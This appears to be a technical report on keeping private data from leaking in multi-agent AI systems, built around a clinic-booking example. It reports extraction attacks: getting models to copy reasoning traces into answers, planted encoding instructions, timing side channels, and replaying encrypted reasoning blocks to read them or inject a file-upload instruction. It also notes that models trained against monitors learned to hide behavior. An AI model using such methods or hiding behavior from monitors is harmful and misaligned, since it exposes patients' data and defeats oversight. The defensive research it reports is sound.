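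Format-preserving encryption turns a value into another of the same format, so a 16-digit card number becomes another 16-digit number and a date becomes another valid date. *Prϵϵmpt* (2025), by Amrita Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, defines it as a function that takes a secret key K, a format N (the finite set of valid values) and a plaintext x, and returns a ciphertext y = E(K, N, x). For a given key, the function permutes N, so every valid value maps to exactly one valid value and anyone with the key can reverse the mapping. If only the clinic and the insurer have the key, the scheduler's software will accept and forward the encrypted insurance number, but the scheduler can't recover the original.

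Noise suits numbers that the recipient needs only approximately. The usual guarantee is metric differential privacy. It requires that for any two possible inputs x and x′ and any output y,

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) = y]

where M is the randomizing procedure, d is the distance between the inputs and ε sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values protecting more. Take an age in years with ε = 1. Someone who sees the noisy age can favor 54 over 55 by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. For 54 against 64, the limit is e¹⁰, about 22,000. The noise therefore conceals the exact age but hardly conceals the decade.

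The Preempt system removes sensitive values from a prompt before the prompt reaches a hosted model, encrypting those whose format matters and adding noise to those whose magnitude matters. Its design covers one user and one model owner, as Ogundoyin and Ikram point out, so it has no rule for a value that one agent may read and another may not.

For the clinic, stand-ins have three weaknesses:

- The scheduler needs the real phone number. An encrypted one would look valid and might belong to a stranger, who would then get a call about Ana Ruiz's appointment.
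- Format-preserving encryption is deterministic, so the same patient produces the same ciphertext at every booking. The scheduler could link her visits and learn how often she comes. Formats with few possible values are a further problem. Ogundoyin and Ikram found that three-digit credit scores fell below the minimum size for their encryption method.
- A diagnosis in a sentence has no format to preserve and no magnitude to blur. Someone has to rewrite the sentence or cut it.

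Stand-ins also don't let the recipient calculate with what they conceal, which takes other kinds of encryption.

### Labels that travel with the data

Controls on a single message do nothing about what happens to the data afterwards. Information-flow control attaches a label to each item that names its permitted readers, and software carries the labels along as agents combine items. If an output draws on items x₁ to xₙ, its permitted readers R are those who may read every one of them:

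R(output) = R(x₁) ∩ R(x₂) ∩ … ∩ R(xₙ)

Suppose both the clinic and the scheduler may read the phone number, but only the clinic may read the diagnosis. A note that draws on both can go only to the clinic, and the software blocks any attempt to send it to the scheduler. The software decides based on where the text came from and never has to interpret it, so it blocks the note whether the note mentions diabetes or paraphrases it.

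FIDES, a system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues presented in 2025, applies this method to AI agents. Ogundoyin and Ikram describe its goal as noninterference, meaning that restricted data cannot affect what an unauthorized reader sees. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions to hijack an agent, FIDES blocked every policy violation and completed more tasks than simpler label tracking did. The benchmark tests resistance to attacks, so the result doesn't show how much useful work FIDES would block in a system whose agents share too much without being attacked.

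That drawback could be serious at the clinic. If the coordinating agent's model has read the full record, any word it writes afterwards might depend on the diagnosis. A strict system must then give the whole booking request the diagnosis's label and block it, even if it contains only the three permitted fields. The clinic can avoid this by keeping the record out of the model's context and having ordinary code fetch the three fields. Alternatively, a trusted person or program can approve the release, but the protection then depends on their judging it correctly.

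Labels also depend on the recipient's cooperation. Schifter's team built an A2A extension that sends governance flags alongside an answer, which shows that agents can pass each other something like a label. But a receiving agent that can't parse the extension silently drops it and still displays the answer. This is acceptable for notes about where a figure came from. With a privacy label, the sender would need to withhold the data until the recipient agreed to honor the label. Even then, the clinic would have to trust the scheduling company to do so.

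### Checking the recipient as well as the data

Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter called RECONS that considers who is about to receive a value. First they measured where private data goes when a network has more agents. They selected 485 of AgentLeak's scenarios in which agents coordinated with one another, and ran each in six networks with the same model, Qwen3-32B, and the same permissions. Agents beyond the original two had no right to the private value that the researchers tracked. These are the shares of scenarios, without any attack, in which an added agent received it:

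| Network | Agents | An added agent received the value |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 2 | 0% |
| Star | 7 | 35.3% |
| Peer-to-peer | 4 | 45.6% |
| Peer-to-peer | 7 | 44.1% |
| Peer-to-peer | 10 | 44.7% |
| Hierarchy | 7 | 49.9% |

With an attacker inside the hierarchy, the figure reached 52.2%, the top of the range the paper reports. The bottom of the range is 0% by definition, because a two-agent network has no added agents. The share of scenarios with an unauthorized disclosure in any channel is a more informative comparison, and it stayed between 60.6% and 62.8% in every network. Extra agents mostly changed who received the data, and ten peers were no worse than four. The paper also reports that the value reached some unauthorized recipient in 84% to 86% of scenarios. This is hard to reconcile with the lower disclosure rate, because every such case should also count as an unauthorized disclosure.

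In the larger networks, added agents received the value in 57% to 66% of scenarios with GPT-5-mini but in 9% to 12% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Gemini rarely forwarded identifiers such as Social Security numbers, but it passed on criminal histories in 63.6% of cases and internal notes in 36.4%.

The software that connects the agents also mattered. In the hierarchy, Ogundoyin and Ikram looked at runs in which the value had to pass through at least one intermediate agent to reach any added agent. It reached one in 2.8% of those runs with AutoGen and 60.3% with LangGraph. They attribute this to AutoGen's agents having to repeat the value in each message, while LangGraph keeps earlier information in a shared state that later agents can read. The advice to put several steps between the patient record and an outsider may therefore do little to protect Ana Ruiz if all the agents along the way read from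 the same shared state.

Agents disclosed a value in 25.9% of turns where another agent asked them to confirm it, and in less than 3% of any other kind of turn. A question such as "Is this the Ana Ruiz who takes insulin?" therefore deserves more caution than a general request for details.

RECONS checks each message, tool call and memory entry in three steps:

1. **Detect.** Pattern matching and name recognition look for structured values, and a language model looks for private facts in prose.
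2. **Decide.** A fixed policy looks up whether this recipient may have this value. Where the record of the exchange doesn't identify a recipient, as with tool calls, the policy considers only the field.
3. **Transform.** If the recipient isn't authorized, RECONS encrypts identifiers in their original format, replaces names and addresses with pseudonyms, and rewrites sensitive prose. It deletes whatever it can't safely transform.

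If the coordinating agent includes an insurance number in a message to the scheduler, RECONS should encrypt the number, but leave it unchanged in a message to the clinic's billing agent.

The researchers set aside 80 scenarios for tuning and tested on the other 405. They compared RECONS with Presidio, an open-source tool that redacts fixed types of personal data, and with blanket redaction, which removes everything the detector finds. They also tried a version of RECONS with a static list that permits the same fields for every recipient.

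| Control | Unauthorized disclosures remaining | Authorized disclosures kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | see below |
| Presidio | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS with a static list | 29.8% | 100% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

The middle column shows percentages of the 34,581 places in the logs where a private value appeared and should have been protected. A system with no filter scores close to 100% almost automatically, so we can learn little from the 96.7% about how often agents leak. Ogundoyin and Ikram report that the system with no filter kept 0% of authorized disclosures. This must be an error or an unstated convention, since a system that removes nothing should keep them all.

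RECONS and the static list both removed nearly as much as blanket redaction and kept far more of what recipients were entitled to. RECONS's recipient check lowered the remaining disclosures by only about half a percentage point, and it also removed 6% of the authorized ones. The advantage over blanket redaction therefore comes almost entirely from having a list of permitted fields.

The test was a poor test of recipient checks because it had only 303 authorized disclosures, and only 10 of the 405 scenarios had a field that anyone was allowed to receive. In a clinic where the nurse, the billing agent and the scheduler each need different fields, a single list for everyone would either withhold data from some or give too much to others.

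Checking that the immediate recipient is authorized doesn't stop it from passing the information to an agent that isn't. The nursing agent can see the diagnosis, for example, and might then mention it to the scheduler. Ogundoyin and Ikram tried a stricter rule that protected a value whenever an unauthorized agent was reachable through an authorized one. They left it out because it would have blocked 14 of 17 legitimate disclosures.

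Of the 10,116 disclosures that remained after RECONS, 95.5% involved values that the detector had missed, so they never reached the decision step. Nearly all the rest involved a channel with no identifiable recipient. Private facts in prose were the hardest to catch, with 55.7% remaining, compared with 23.3% for identifiers and 17.6% for names and addresses. The filter would probably stop Ana Ruiz's social security number, but a remark that she needs a slot after her glucose test has a good chance of getting through. Tool calls put data in separate fields, but a larger share of disclosures remained in them than in messages (43.9% against 25.2%) because the detector relies partly on surrounding text.

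A filter can't protect a value that its detector misses, however good its policy or its method of disguising values. A fixed schema doesn't depend on detection, so for routine bookings the clinic is better off building the request from three fields than letting a model write it and filtering the result. It would still want a filter for the free-text messages it can't avoid, though about half of the sensitive remarks in them may get through.

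## Do reasoning traces leak, and is it enough to pass on only the answer?

A three-field form keeps Ana Ruiz's diagnosis out of the booking request. The coordinating agent's reasoning trace may still contain it, because a model restates its inputs and considers alternatives before deciding what to send.

*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in two settings. In the first, a model received an invented person's profile with 26 fields and a scenario, such as booking a restaurant table or a medical visit, and had to decide whether to share one of the fields. Twenty profiles and eight scenarios gave 4,160 questions. In the second, agents carried out tasks on simulated websites for shopping, discussion and software development. Most of the findings about traces come from the first setting, which is less realistic but much cheaper to run. All the models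 were open-weight, since many commercial providers don't show the raw trace.

In the first setting, the prompt told eight reasoning models to write placeholders instead of real values in their reasoning, but they mostly did not. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of traces contained at least one real value, with six of the eight models between 49% and 55%. DeepSeek-R1 used a placeholder in 5% of its traces, and the others in about 1% or fewer.

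Most of these leaks are simple repetition. Green and colleagues labeled 100 leaking traces by hand. About three quarters of the labels were for restating a single value, and another 17% were for restating several. For example, when asked about a user's age, the model wrote the age down before considering whether to share it. They conclude that models treat the trace as a hidden scratchpad, where instructions about privacy have little effect. A likely reason, given by Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, is that developers usually train models to follow instructions in their answers but not in their traces.

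Longer reasoning put private data in more of the traces but reduced improper disclosure in the answers. Green and colleagues made three models keep reasoning by inserting words such as "Wait" whenever they were about to stop. When the reasoning grew from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the share of traces containing private data rose by about 12 percentage points, and the share of answers with no improper disclosure rose by about 10. The models had become more cautious in general, and two of the three also withheld more of the data they should have shared.

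### Leaks that appear only in the trace

An answer without private data can therefore come with a trace full of it. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) counted how often this happens. Each model acted as an assistant for an organization such as a hospital, with three people's records in its instructions and a rule to give personal data only to the person concerned. A logged-in user then tried to get someone else's record, for example by quoting a wrong social security number and asking the assistant to correct it.

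Among replies whose reasoning finished within the length limit, 3% to 49% leaked protected data only in the trace. The table covers seven of the eight models and omits Apertus 70B, which rarely reasoned without extra prompting.

| Model | Leak in trace or answer | Leak in answer | Leak only in trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 89% | 75% | 13% |
| Apertus 8B | 87% | 79% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 65% | 42% | 22% |
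| Qwen3 32B | 50% | 23% | 27% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 50% | 0% | 49% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 16% | 0% | 16% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3% | 0% | 3% |

A low figure in the last column can mean that the model rarely wrote out the records at all, as with Gemma 4 31B. It can also mean that the model usually leaked them in the answer, as Apertus 8B did, which left few replies that could leak only in the trace.

These rates come from deliberate attempts to extract data, but some models also leaked without one. When the user asked only about the deadline for a form, Olmo 3 7B Think reproduced other people's records in 32% of its replies, compared with 0% to 7% for the other models.

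A trace can also contain conclusions that appear in none of the inputs. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested compositional leakage within a single agent on 1,000 tasks. In each task, results from several tools together supported a sensitive conclusion that the task didn't require. In one illustration, an agent preparing an expense report connects a restaurant charge, a recruiter's contact card and a search about non-compete agreements, and tells the user's manager that the user may be looking for another job.

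The share of answers that revealed the sensitive conclusion fell from 89.4% to 81.4% when reasoning was switched on, averaged over four models. But 82.4% of the reasoning traces also revealed it, and in 11% of the 4,000 runs the conclusion appeared only in the trace. The team designed every task to make such a conclusion possible, so these rates don't show how often such leaks happen in ordinary use.

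Asking a model to write out its steps can also lead it to reveal information it was told to withhold. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) placed personal data in a prompt, told six models not to repeat it, and then asked for it. On average, the models disclosed the data in 52.3% of trials when asked plainly and 86.3% when asked to list their reasoning steps before answering. With Llama 3.3, disclosure of social security numbers rose from 4% to 100%. The researchers wrote the second prompt to get around the rule, and the steps appeared in the visible reply. The result therefore shows more about the risk of requesting an explanation than about the traces that reasoning models write by themselves.

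### Summaries of the reasoning

Some providers return a summary of the reasoning instead of the raw trace, but a summary can repeat the secret. Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, gave models confidential information and a password, and told them to reveal the information only to users who supplied the password and never to reveal the password itself. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never leaked either one in its answers to users without the password, but its reasoning summaries often contained the password.

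In one example, a user asked for a campfire story but had forgotten the password. The model politely refused in its answer, but the summary above the answer quoted the password while explaining why the model had to refuse. Anyone who could see the summary could have used the password in the next message. This example comes from a 2025 model, and providers may have changed how they write summaries since then. A clinic that forwards or logs summaries should still check them for patient data, as it would any other text.

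### Cleaning the trace

The clinic can't rely on telling the model to keep private data out of the trace. When Otroshi Shahreza added an instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning, it didn't significantly reduce trace-only leaks in any model tested. In Olmo 3 7B Think, they rose from 13% to 17%.

Another option is to edit the trace before the model uses it. Green and colleagues let each model finish reasoning, replaced every private value in the trace with a placeholder, and then had the model write its answer. On average, usefulness, measured as the percentage of appropriate fields that the models disclosed, fell by 8.1 points, while the percentage of answers without an improper disclosure rose by only 3.1 points. The four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost 12 to 15 points of usefulness, but QwQ-32B lost only 2 and DeepSeek-R1 itself gained 5. A further test suggested that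 these last two models took personal data from the original prompt rather than from their traces, so the placeholders hardly affected their answers.

Training works better than instructions. Puerto and colleagues taught models to follow instructions inside the trace, using examples unrelated to privacy. They took solutions to school math problems and rewrote the reasoning to follow a rule, such as using bullet points or imitating Albert Einstein. They also trained two small sets of additional weights, one for the trace and one for the answer, and switched between them partway through each reply.

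Across six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, this raised privacy scores by an average of about 22 percentage points on each of two benchmarks. The largest gain was 51.9 points. Puerto and colleagues warn that the method can make models less useful. Their detector also looked only for exact matches, so it would miss a paraphrased secret. *SALT* (2025) describes a method that requires no retraining. It adjusts a model's internal activations while the model reasons, and the paper reports less leakage in the traces of three models. Both methods require access to the model's internals, so a clinic that rents its models can't use them.

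Training on traces could also make them less useful to an auditor. Puerto and colleagues cite earlier research in which penalizing a model for behavior that a monitor found in its reasoning taught the model to hide that behavior instead of stopping it. Their method doesn't train against a monitor, which should lower this risk.

### Passing on only the answer

The simplest remedy is to let the agent reason freely, delete the trace, and send only the answer. This needs no access to the model's internals, and the agent still benefits from having reasoned. How much this would reduce leaks depends on the model. Among the models in the table above, deleting the trace would cut the leak rate of Olmo 3.1 32B Think from 50% to almost zero, but that of Apertus 8B only from 87% to 79%. In the experiment by Qiao and colleagues, 92.4% of runs leaked in the trace or the answer, and 81.4% would still have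 leaked without the trace.

Deleting the trace also requires knowing where it ends. Models normally write a marker between the reasoning and the answer, but they sometimes resume reasoning after it. Green and colleagues found reasoning in 5.6% of answers on average and in 26.4% for the worst model. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 declined to give a user's age, then resumed reasoning in the answer and stated that the user was 41. A program that deletes everything before the marker would have passed on the age. The clinic would still need a filter on the answer, or a form with no field for stray text.

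An attacker may also get the model to copy its reasoning into the answer. Green and colleagues added an instruction to repeat any text that began with a typical trace opening, such as "Okay". In 24.7% of cases on average, this revealed at least one private field that a similar attack on the model's instructions did not. A compromised scheduler could send the clinic's agent such an instruction in a message.

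Traces can also leak data later in a conversation, because some systems keep them for the model to build on. Otroshi Shahreza tested this by removing another person's record after the first reply, so that the data remained only in the trace, and then asking the model what it had found. Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations, Apertus 8B in 2 of 22 and Qwen3 8B in 2 of 107. Four other models never did. An agent that received the trace in a hand-off could repeat the data in much the same way, and the people running that agent could read the trace themselves. Some providers instead encrypt the trace they return for use in the next request.

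### What the recipient loses

A recipient that gets only the answer can't see which options the sender rejected, how confident it was, or why it made an unusual request. If the clinic asks for a slot before nine, the scheduler can't tell whether Ana Ruiz prefers early mornings or has to fast for a blood test. It might then offer her an afternoon slot she can't use.

Green and colleagues provide some evidence that reasoning helps the model that produces it. When reasoning was switched off, the proportion of appropriate fields that three models disclosed fell by an average of 10.75 percentage points. An agent that deletes its trace after writing its answer avoids this loss. The experiment doesn't show whether a second agent would do better if it could read the first one's trace.

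How much a trace helps the recipient probably depends on the task. A scheduler can book an appointment without one, but a specialist's agent reviewing a proposed treatment may need to know why the clinic's agent ruled out the alternatives. The sender can often meet that need with a short explanation written for the recipient. For example, the clinic's agent can write "must be before nine" to let the scheduler know that the time is fixed, without mentioning the blood test. The clinic has to check the explanation like any other text in the message.

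### What an answer reveals without stating it

An answer can disclose a record without quoting it, and reasoning can make such answers more accurate. Otroshi Shahreza had users ask for facts that the model could work out from someone else's record, such as the age difference between them or whether the person had a mental-health diagnosis. To rule out lucky guesses, the study repeated each question with one detail of the record changed so that the correct answer was different. Turning on reasoning raised the share of pairs in which both answers were correct from 26% to 91% for Apertus 8B and from 19% to 75% for Qwen3 8B. The two Gemma models mostly declined to answer.

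Refusing didn't always protect the person either. With reasoning on, Qwen3 32B refused the mental-health question for 75% of people who had a psychiatric diagnosis and 25% of those who didn't. It usually answered "no" for the remaining people without a diagnosis. The model had checked the diagnosis before deciding whether to refuse, so a refusal would suggest that the person had one even if the trace were deleted.

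### Can a harmless answer give away a secret?

The answers in those tests were about the protected record, but Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, tested whether a secret affects answers to unrelated requests. They put a random number in a model's instructions, told the model never to reveal it, and made requests such as "Generate 20 random 2-digit numbers". The eight commercial models they tested refused all 160 direct requests for the secret.

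The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker uses the same public model with secrets of its own choosing and collects the answers. The main test used 1,000 secrets, with ten answers per secret to each request.
2. It trains a small language model, called a decoder, to predict the secret from the answers.
3. It sends harmless requests to the victim's assistant and runs the decoder on the replies.

With two-digit secrets, the best version of the attack recovered every test secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, it recovered the whole secret in 82% of cases from Claude and 44% from Gemini. With eight digits, it recovered 41% of individual digits from Gemini, compared with 10% expected from guessing. On two of the eight models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, the attack never did better than chance with secrets of four or more digits.

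Fairoze and colleagues think the main cause is suppression, meaning that a model told to protect a number avoids writing it even by coincidence. They define suppression as

1 − P(secret) / 10^(−N)

where P(secret) is how often the protected number appears among the N-digit numbers the model writes, and 10^(−N) is how often it would appear by chance. The value is 0 if the model writes the secret as often as chance predicts and 1 if it never writes it.

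Suppose a model picks numbers from 00 to 99 at random, with equal probability, but always skips its secret, 47. In a list of 500 numbers, any other number has a 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, chance of being absent. On average, fewer than one of the 99 other numbers would be missing, so an attacker who checked which numbers were absent would have very few candidates for the secret. Real models don't pick numbers with equal probability, which is why the attacker needs a decoder trained on that particular model.

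Across the eight models, those that suppressed their secret more strongly generally leaked more. The correlation comes mostly from the gap between models that leak and models that don't. Suppression can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.6 suppressed its secret less than GPT-5.4 did but leaked more. In another test, which used real users' requests, a decoder identified a one-digit secret from Claude's replies 61% of the time, even with every digit deleted from them.

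Stronger secrecy instructions seemed to make the secret easier to recover. With Claude and a two-digit secret, the decoder got 64% of digits right under a long, formal confidentiality policy but only 5% under "Keep it private". GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under every wording. The decoder was trained on only one instruction, of medium strength, so poor transfer to the short one may explain part of the drop. The test also used only ten secrets. Weakening the clinic's instructions on this evidence would be a mistake, since a model with weaker instructions might reveal the secret when asked.

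The highest recovery rates also depend on favorable conditions. They are the best results over many combinations of request and decoder, and the requests that worked best asked for long lists of numbers. Open-ended requests revealed almost nothing about two-digit secrets. When the context also contained other numbers, as a patient record would, recovery of complete four-digit secrets from Claude and Gemini averaged between 0.3% and 2.3%, far above the 0.01% expected from guessing but far below 82%. The attacker has to know the secret's length and which model the victim uses, and the instructions have to single out the value as secret. Cost is less of an obstacle, since preparing the four-digit attack on Claude took about $5,000 in model usage and the attacker could reuse the decoder on anyone whose assistant ran the same model.

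For the clinic, a test on personal facts is more relevant than the one on numbers. Fairoze and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a random selection of facts about an invented user and asked it to write routine messages. A decoder judged from each message whether a given fact had been in the context. It detected 64% of the facts that were present but wrongly reported 32% of those that were absent. When the team adjusted it to raise false alarms only 2.4% of the time, it detected 14%, compared with 8% for a language model that looked for the facts in the text. The test covered 15 facts from one profile, so it shows that a message can contain traces of unstated facts, but not how reliably an attacker could learn Ana Ruiz's diagnosis from a booking request.

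Fairoze and colleagues also tested an active attack, in which the attacker's message told an assistant to encode a social security number as counts of exclamation marks. The attack recovered the full number in 52 of 70 trials with Claude and 29 of 70 with Gemini, although neither model revealed it when asked directly. Because the attacker had planted the code, these replies were not ordinary harmless answers.

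Filtering can't reliably remove this kind of signal, since no single word contains the secret. Fairoze and colleagues suggest training models so that their answers don't depend on the protected value. This may be feasible for a short PIN, because developers can list every possible value, but the researchers see no clear way to do it for free text such as a diagnosis. For routine bookings, keeping the record out of the model's context also prevents the diagnosis from leaking through a trace or an answer, unless other facts in the context suggest it.

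## Does encrypting reasoning keep it secret?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't give customers the raw reasoning traces of their models. They return each trace in an encrypted reasoning block, which the customer's software sends back with its next request. Only the provider has the key. Anthropic calls these blocks "thinking blocks", OpenAI "reasoning items" and Google "thought signatures".

The blocks make this round trip because the provider's server often keeps no record of a conversation between requests. Suppose the clinic's coordinating agent needs to look up free appointments. The model reasons about the request, calls the calendar tool and stops. The clinic's software runs the tool, then sends a new request with the result and the whole conversation. Without the block, the model would have to continue without its earlier reasoning. According to Google's developer guide *Thought signatures*,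 Gemini 3 models reject this second request if it omits the block.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for this design. Encryption makes it harder for competitors to collect traces and train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. It also prevents customers from altering the reasoning to steer the model. Finally, the customer stores the block, so the provider doesn't have to.

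OpenAI returns encrypted blocks by default to customers who have turned off storage or have a zero-data-retention arrangement. A clinic might choose such an arrangement so that OpenAI doesn't store patient data. Any patient data in the trace then stays in the clinic's own logs, in encrypted form. The clinic wants to hide Ana Ruiz's diagnosis from outsiders, but OpenAI can read the whole trace and the clinic can't.

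### What it takes to open a block

No provider had published the details of its encryption by July 2026, but the format of the blocks points to authenticated encryption with associated data (AEAD). To create a block, the server computes

(C, T) = Encrypt(K, N, A, P)

where P is the trace, K is the secret key and N is a nonce, a value that the server should use only once with that key. A is the associated data, which consists of facts about the block that need not be secret. The server gets back the ciphertext C and an authentication tag T, a short code that depends on the key and on everything else.

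When the block comes back, the server computes

Decrypt(K, N, A′, C, T)

where A′ contains the corresponding facts about the new request. If A′ differs from A, or if anyone has altered the nonce, ciphertext or tag, the server gets an error instead of the trace.

This protects only against changes in the facts the provider chose to include in A. If A contains only a version number, a genuine block will open in any conversation. The server also has to take the facts from a source it trusts, such as the logged-in account. Otherwise, someone who copied the block could copy the old facts with it.

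Suppose a reasoning trace mentions Ana Ruiz's diabetes, and the provider ties the encrypted block to the clinic's account, the earlier messages and the model. To tie it to the messages, the provider can use a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. Someone who has only the block can't reproduce the conversation behind that hash. The table shows which kind of binding would, by itself, stop each replay by someone who has the complete log.

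| Use of the unaltered block | Bound to account | Bound to earlier messages | Bound to model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief sends the whole conversation from another account | Stopped | Allowed | Allowed |
| A clinic employee moves the block into a different conversation | Allowed | Stopped | Allowed |
| A clinic employee sends the whole conversation to a different model | Allowed | Allowed | Stopped |
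| A clinic employee sends the whole conversation to the same model again | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The server can't distinguish the last case from a retry after a lost connection. To prevent that case, the provider would have to record which blocks it had already accepted, which would lose part of the benefit of storing nothing.

### Blocks that opened in other people's accounts

In May 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green described a weekend of experiments on encrypted reasoning blocks from OpenAI and Anthropic in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. (He is not the Green of *Leaky Thoughts*.) The server returned an error whenever he altered the ciphertext, but not when he replayed unaltered blocks later in the same session, in other sessions or in other accounts. OpenAI also accepted blocks produced by its other models, while Anthropic was more restrictive.

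Matthew Green concluded that each provider was probably using a single key for all customers. Customers with zero data retention might care, because the secrecy of everyone's stored reasoning would depend on one key that rarely changes.

A shared key also makes repeated nonces more likely. In common AEAD schemes, a repeated nonce can reveal information about both texts. Anthropic's nonces appeared to be 12 bytes long, which he considered probably a bit too short. If the server picks them at random, the chance that two blocks share a nonce reaches one in a million after about 390 billion blocks, and with a global key, every customer's blocks count toward that total.

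A server may accept a replayed block without the model using it. Most of the replayed blocks had no visible effect. In one test, however, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number in one session, and the number appeared in a reply on a different account after the replay. When the original session included an instruction not to reveal the data, the model mostly obeyed it even after the replay. By the end of May, there was clear evidence that the blocks weren't bound to an account or conversation, but little evidence that an outsider could reliably read them.

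Matthew Green also found that encrypted reasoning can leak information through its size and timing. He gave a model a secret byte and told it never to reveal the value. He then asked it to do a short calculation if a chosen bit of the byte was 0 and a long one if it was 1, with the same visible answer either way. He ran ten trials for each of the eight bits. The amount of reasoning depended on the bit, which changed the length of the encrypted block, the token count and the response time.

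A caller who never sees a block could use the same idea on the clinic by asking the booking agent a question that takes longer to work out if Ana Ruiz has diabetes, then timing the reply. An ordinary question would probably give a much weaker signal than an artificial calculation. But tying blocks to accounts or conversations wouldn't remove the signal, and padding blocks to a uniform length would hide their size but not the response time. Matthew Green suggests that models may need to apply a policy before they reason about a secret, though he notes that applying a policy often requires reasoning.

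He reported both findings to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce them. Anthropic said it saw no security implications in replays or side channels, but that it might change its advice to developers.

### Reading a block through another model

Panfilov and colleagues showed in August 2026 that outsiders could read the blocks of all three providers without breaking the encryption. A model needs its earlier reasoning in plaintext to continue from it, so the provider's server decrypts the block. Providers train their strongest models not to disclose this text, but the server would also decrypt a strong model's block for a weaker model with fewer safeguards. The team got such models to reveal the blocks' contents. Of the six Claude models they compared, only Fable 5 produced blocks that none of the others could use.

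The recovered text seems close to the original. For 120 programming problems per model, Panfilov and colleagues compared its length with the number of reasoning tokens the provider reported. The median ratio was 1.00 for each provider, and 82% to 89% of traces were within 5% of the original length. Matching lengths don't prove that the words match, and the team had no original traces to check against.

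The greater privacy risk came from blocks that people had already published. Developers often share logs of their agents' sessions on GitHub and Hugging Face. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such logs and decoded 315,320 blocks from them. They then used a language model to search the text for private data, and counted 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys, and 367 items of personal data. Only 0.3% of the blocks contained sensitive data, but 4.9% of the sessions had at least one such block.

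These totals overstate what encryption had been hiding. They include benchmark runs, in which agents worked with invented people's details. The team recovered 704 sensitive items of all kinds from real users' sessions, and 640 of them also appeared in the readable part of the log. The other 64 appeared only in the encrypted reasoning. Some may have come from the agent's memory of earlier sessions, and others may have remained in a block after the user deleted them from the visible text. However, the team searched only logs that people had chosen to publish, and expects private logs to contain more sensitive data.

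Asking an agent to clean up a log could make the problem worse. When users asked for this, the model reread the session and listed in its reasoning the values it had to remove. If the clinic asked its agent to anonymize Ana Ruiz's session before sharing it, her name and diagnosis might disappear from the visible text but appear in a new reasoning block.

The missing binding also weakened integrity. Panfilov and colleagues had one model reason about an instruction to copy presentation files to an outside server, then placed the resulting block in an unrelated session with another model. When a user asked for a script to add a slide to a presentation, the second model treated the block as its own earlier reasoning and wrote a script that also uploaded the file. The block's authentication tag was valid because nobody had altered the block, and a person reading the conversation would not have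 seen the malicious instruction.

### What the providers changed

After the team reported these problems, all three providers acknowledged the report, and the attacks stopped working. OpenAI and Anthropic have since documented new limits on where a block can be used. For Anthropic, the details are in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a guide for developers, and Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking*, which explains the reasons for the change. This is how the rules stood in late 2026:

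| Block tied to | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The organization; from GPT-6.2, also the end user if the developer supplies an identifier | The account or a linked one, for Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 |
| Earlier messages | From GPT-6.2 | For everyone on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2; for accounts created since August 31, 2026 on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 |
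| Model | The same family, and no move to a less capable model | Depends on the pair of models |
| If the check fails | The server drops the block | The server drops the block, or returns an error if earlier messages have changed |

Both companies present these rules mainly as protection against distillation. Anthropic also says that tying blocks to accounts helps protect privacy if a transcript leaks, because the blocks can contain private information that nobody notices when inspecting the transcript.

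The protection still has gaps. OpenAI's check on the end user passes if the developer never supplies an identifier, so it does not separate the patients of a clinic that supplies none. OpenAI's check on earlier messages detects edits but allows whole messages to be deleted. The clinic could delete the message that contained Ana Ruiz's diagnosis, and a block that mentions the diagnosis would still work.

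Older Anthropic models such as Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5 can still use one another's reasoning blocks. Anthropic tells developers who remove secrets or personal data from a conversation to also remove every reasoning block after the first place the data appeared.

Rules that apply only to new blocks don't protect the ones already in public logs. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that providers retire the old keys, which would make those blocks permanently unreadable but also prevent customers from resuming old sessions. They advise anyone who has shared a log with its blocks to treat whatever the model reasoned about as exposed. That means changing any passwords it reasoned about. The clinic can't change a diagnosis, so it should remove the blocks before a log leaves its control.

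Even if encrypted blocks were perfectly bound to their model, conversation and account, that model would still have the trace in plaintext, and someone might get it to reveal the contents. Panfilov and colleagues call the blocks "semi-hidden" for this reason and recommend training models to refuse such requests.

### What binding costs

Stricter binding makes it harder to move a task from one model to another. The clinic might use an expensive model to work out what kind of visit Ana Ruiz needs, then a cheaper one to book it. With OpenAI, moving to a less capable model loses the earlier reasoning. Some switches between Anthropic's models also lose it. For example, Opus 5.5 can't read blocks from Fable 5.1.

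The cheaper model still gets the visible conversation, but it may have to repeat reasoning the first model had already done. Anthropic warns in its support article that dropping blocks can "significantly increase output tokens", but gives no figure there. If the clinic keeps the blocks in its stored history and returns to the first model, that model can read them again.

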